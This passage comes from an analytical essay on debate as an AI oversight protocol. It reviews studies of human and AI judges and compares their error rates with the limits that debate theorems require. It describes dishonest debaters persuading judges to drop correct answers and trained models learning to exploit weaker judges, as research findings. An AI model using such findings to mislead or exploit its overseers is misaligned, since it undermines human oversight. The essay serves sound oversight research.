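In their own study, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues also withheld no information from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each over three rounds. The study collected 507 human judgements in five conditions, and more than 75,000 from AI judges.

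In the basic condition, 92 people chose a statement before and after reading one debate, and the share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, and of the 38 who started out right, 4 switched to a wrong one. Among 80 people who heard a single consultant instead, the share who were right fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent accuracy is not high. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 answers would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time. The debate group also started below 50 percent, and the difference between the two groups' final accuracy could be due to chance.

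The 35 people who kept a wrong answer matter most for the theorems, because they suggest persistent error. People with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, were still wrong 56 percent of the time after the debate, compared with 30 percent for people with a true general belief. Carro and colleagues later combined individual answers into three-person votes. These groups were right 83 percent of the time when most members held the true belief and 42 percent when most held the false one. Confidence only partly tracked accuracy, since the most confident 28 percent of judgements were still wrong a quarter of the time.

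The participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment measures how people judge claims they cannot check. One debater says that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, the other insists that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speed, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. In the pull-request debate, by contrast, the judge settles the matter by checking a version number.

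*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and GPT-4o argued about 121 factual claims. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancy sessions. Judges who were confident in a wrong answer before a debate gave it up afterward only a third of the time.

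The consultancy sessions also show how much a judge's error depends on what the judge has just heard. In 140 of them, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge kept it only 49 percent of the time. Most debate theorems don't account for a debater who persuades the judge to abandon a correct answer before the judge reaches the leaf.

### Weaker AI models as judges

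The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had much more knowledge of the ten topics than the human judges did, and debate helped them less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 percent before the debates to 90 percent after them. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate judge, improved from 93 to 96 percent.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) studied the judge as a source of rewards. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution. The experiments used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of strong and weak models.

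The judges were scored on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the theorems' terms, soundness improved and completeness stayed about the same.

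The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of trusting it. In the two unsuccessful pairs, neither condition held, and the judges checked much less after a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Still, none of the theorems models the error that arises when a judge stops checking because someone else seems to have checked.

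In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative alternative to debate. Two expert models that disagree look for the point that their disagreement depends on, and either may change its answer. The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Weak AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after this exchange, 49.2 percent after a debate, and 57.0 percent after reading two independent explanations with no exchange.

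The judges contributed little to the 62.1 percent. The two experts agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The figure therefore measures how often two cooperative experts settle on the correct answer. Always trusting the better expert of each pair would have given 64.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a dishonest expert would threaten both protocols. Soundness is a guarantee against dishonest experts, so this result can only be evidence about completeness.

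### Why a wrong verdict is not a wrong leaf answer

The human judges in these studies read a transcript and chose a side. The debates did not split the question into a tree or end in a small question that the judge answered separately. The closest theoretical model is the 2018 game, in which each leaf is a complete transcript and p is the judge's chance of misjudging it. But p applies only to transcripts in which the honest debater has played the winning strategy. If an honest debater overlooks the decisive fact and the judge sides with the dishonest one, that wrong verdict does not count toward p.

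Suppose an experiment does use a tree. Each of 1,000 debates ends in one yes-or-no leaf question, and 700 verdicts are right. In some debates, a correct leaf answer would lead to the wrong verdict because a debater argued badly or the split was invalid, so a mistake by the judge produces the right verdict.

| Debates in which a correct leaf answer gives the right verdict | Judge's error rate at the leaf | Right verdicts from correct leaf answers | Right verdicts from leaf mistakes | Total |
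|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| 750 | 10% | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| 700 | 0% | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Overall accuracy could therefore be 70 percent whether the judge gets every leaf right or gets almost a third of them wrong. In the last row, raising the leaf error rate from zero to 1 in 1,024 would change the total by less than one debate, so no practical improvement in counting verdicts would show whether this judge meets the limit.

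The choice of questions distorts the figure too. Testing whether debate helps requires questions that judges often get wrong. Carro and colleagues made their false statements deliberately plausible, and Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the experts had disagreed. These question sets match neither the natural distribution nor the one that trained debaters would produce.

Most of the debaters were also told to argue for a side without having learned, from thousands of verdicts, which arguments mislead the judge. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results concern average robustness rather than the worst claims an adversary could reach.

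### When the debaters have trained

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic delayed the judge's decline, comes closer to the induced distribution. They measured the decline by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. This correlation reflects wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, but it is not an error rate, so it can't be compared with a theorem's limit.

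The experiments also measured the share of questions that the trained system answers correctly, which is the quantity the prover-estimator theorem bounds. This share peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained with rewards from an answer key. The theorem does not apply to these results because the debates consisted of a solution and a critique, with no recursive tree.

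When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, and an additional round of debate compensated for this. Additional rounds made no measurable difference in the debates of Elasky and colleagues, where the debaters were untrained. The two studies used different tasks and models, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about applying results from untrained debaters to training.

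In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts. The debates did not become more truthful, which they attribute to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. It is hard to tell whether that mismatch or a weak model was responsible, because the debaters started from a model with only a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the leaf judge's answers instead of rewarding it with the protocol's payoffs.

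Guan and Hou's debates did end in leaf questions, but larger AI models answered these, and the two researchers treated the answers as correct. They reasoned that anyone with basic reading skills could easily answer the questions in their data set. Other researchers have since asked people questions from the same data set.

### Questions put to people directly

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked more than 420 people 1,886 questions from nine sources, without any debate. On the hard part of the reading test that Guan and Hou used, individuals were right 51.5 percent of the time and three-person majorities 61.1 percent. A leaf question about a single sentence would be easier than these, but human accuracy on it still has to be measured.

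Across the nine sources, individual accuracy ranged from 9.5 percent on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, to 79.8 percent on short factual questions. Voting usually improved accuracy, but not on two of the three tests that involve spotting deception. On one of those two, individuals and majorities were both right 73.3 percent of the time. If each person had a 73.3 percent chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, majorities of three would have been right at least 82 percent of the time. The test had only 60 questions, so the gap could be due to chance, but people making the same mistakes would also produce it.

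In another condition, an AI model split a question into sub-tasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. This resembles asking leaf questions, but the accuracy figures are for the final answers. Splitting helped with long texts and factual searches, but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the sub-tasks were about the topic of a conversation and not about whether the AI system in it was deceiving anyone. If so, people could have answered every sub-task correctly and still missed the deception.

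*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that followed in October, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many of the items were typical oversight tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Committees of three, working without help, were right on 62.5 percent of the items.

Shi and colleagues also measured how strongly judges' errors correlate, which matters for panels. The correlation was 0.41 between a human committee and an AI model, and 0.60 between two AI models. By the formula for effective votes, a human committee and an AI model together count as about 1.4 independent votes, and two AI models count as 1.25.

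People who had help from an AI model made mistakes more like the model's own. On items that one model got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 percent of the time, while committees that saw three possible answers from an AI assistant were right 20.6 percent of the time. The two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same. This was not a controlled comparison, so the assistance may not explain all of the difference. If judges in a debate used an assistant similar to the debaters, the debaters could predict many of the judges' errors from their own.

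Few studies seem to score people's answers to leaf questions separately from the verdicts of whole debates. The closest available evidence comes from asking people questions directly, but most of those questions are larger than a leaf question should be.

### How large is the gap?

The table divides measured error rates by each of the two limits for protocols with ρ = 4. It shows what the gap would be if people did no better on leaf questions than on the questions in these studies.

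| What the judges did | Wrong answers | Multiple of 1 in 1,024 | Multiple of 1 in 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged debates about scientific discoveries | 42.4% | 430 | 2,200 |
| People judged debates about COVID-19 claims | 29.9% | 310 | 1,500 |
| Committees of three answered oversight questions directly | 37.5% | 380 | 1,900 |
| Majorities of three answered the questions they were best at, on a test of deception | 16.7% | 170 | 850 |
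| Gemini 3 Flash judged debates about scientific discoveries | 4.0% | 41 | 210 |

Decomposition is supposed to close this gap by producing easier questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats it as useful whenever people judge the sub-tasks better than the original task. The theorems need a much larger improvement. Splitting the questions would have to eliminate 99.7 percent of the committees' mistakes to bring their error rate down from 37.5 percent to 1 in 1,024. That seems possible for a version number that anyone can look up, but much less likely for a question about how relevant one experiment is to another.

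Other protocols tolerate more error. Doubly-efficient debate with K = 1 works if at most a third of people are wrong on each question. Xu and colleagues' participants were wrong 56.5 percent of the time on average, excluding the short factual questions, so more than a third of them must have been wrong on at least some questions. The COVID-19 judges were wrong slightly less than a third of the time when averaged over claims, but the limit applies to each claim separately. A majority vote over fixed questions with a 20 percent margin could work with an error rate of 16.7 percent, but not with 37.5 percent.

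Most of these samples were too small to confirm a very low error rate. Even if all 92 people in Carro and colleagues' basic condition had been right, the result would have ruled out only error rates above about 3 percent. Shi and colleagues' 3,957 items are enough to test an error limit of 1 in 1,024, but the team required the answer keys to be only 90 percent accurate, so a perfect judge could appear to exceed that limit.

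### The case for measuring whole debates

Developers ultimately need correct verdicts, and testing leaf answers can miss failures that testing verdicts would catch, such as a word used in two senses or a wrongly specified sub-task. If trained debaters and their judge reached the correct verdict on 3,000 questions with known answers, that would be stronger evidence about that system than a low leaf error rate. Developers would still need either the theorems, with their assumptions about leaf questions, or some other reason to expect similar performance on questions without known answers.

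Comparing protocols is easier than measuring a very small error rate. If the judge, the questions and the answer key stay the same, a difference of 10 points is probably due to the protocol, whatever the leaf error rate is. The ranking may still change with the judge. In Jiang and colleagues' study, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones. A developer should therefore run the comparison with the judge they plan to use.

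These studies are most useful for finding the kinds of question that people misjudge. Developers should keep those questions out of debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed. A few hundred answers are enough to reveal an error rate of 40 percent. Two obvious cases to watch for are people who hold a false general belief and conversations in which an AI system may be deceiving someone. The studies can also show where people do fairly well. For example, the unaided committees in Shi and colleagues' study recognized 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans in one data set.

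With small changes, the same experiments could also measure leaf error. For example, after the debate about supersonic aircraft, the experimenter could ask the judge whether Concorde carried paying passengers in 1976 and let the judge look it up. If the judge answers correctly but still picks the false statement, the judge has not made a leaf error, and the problem is with the debaters or the decomposition. If the judge answers incorrectly even after looking it up, the experimenter has found a leaf question that a trained debater could exploit.
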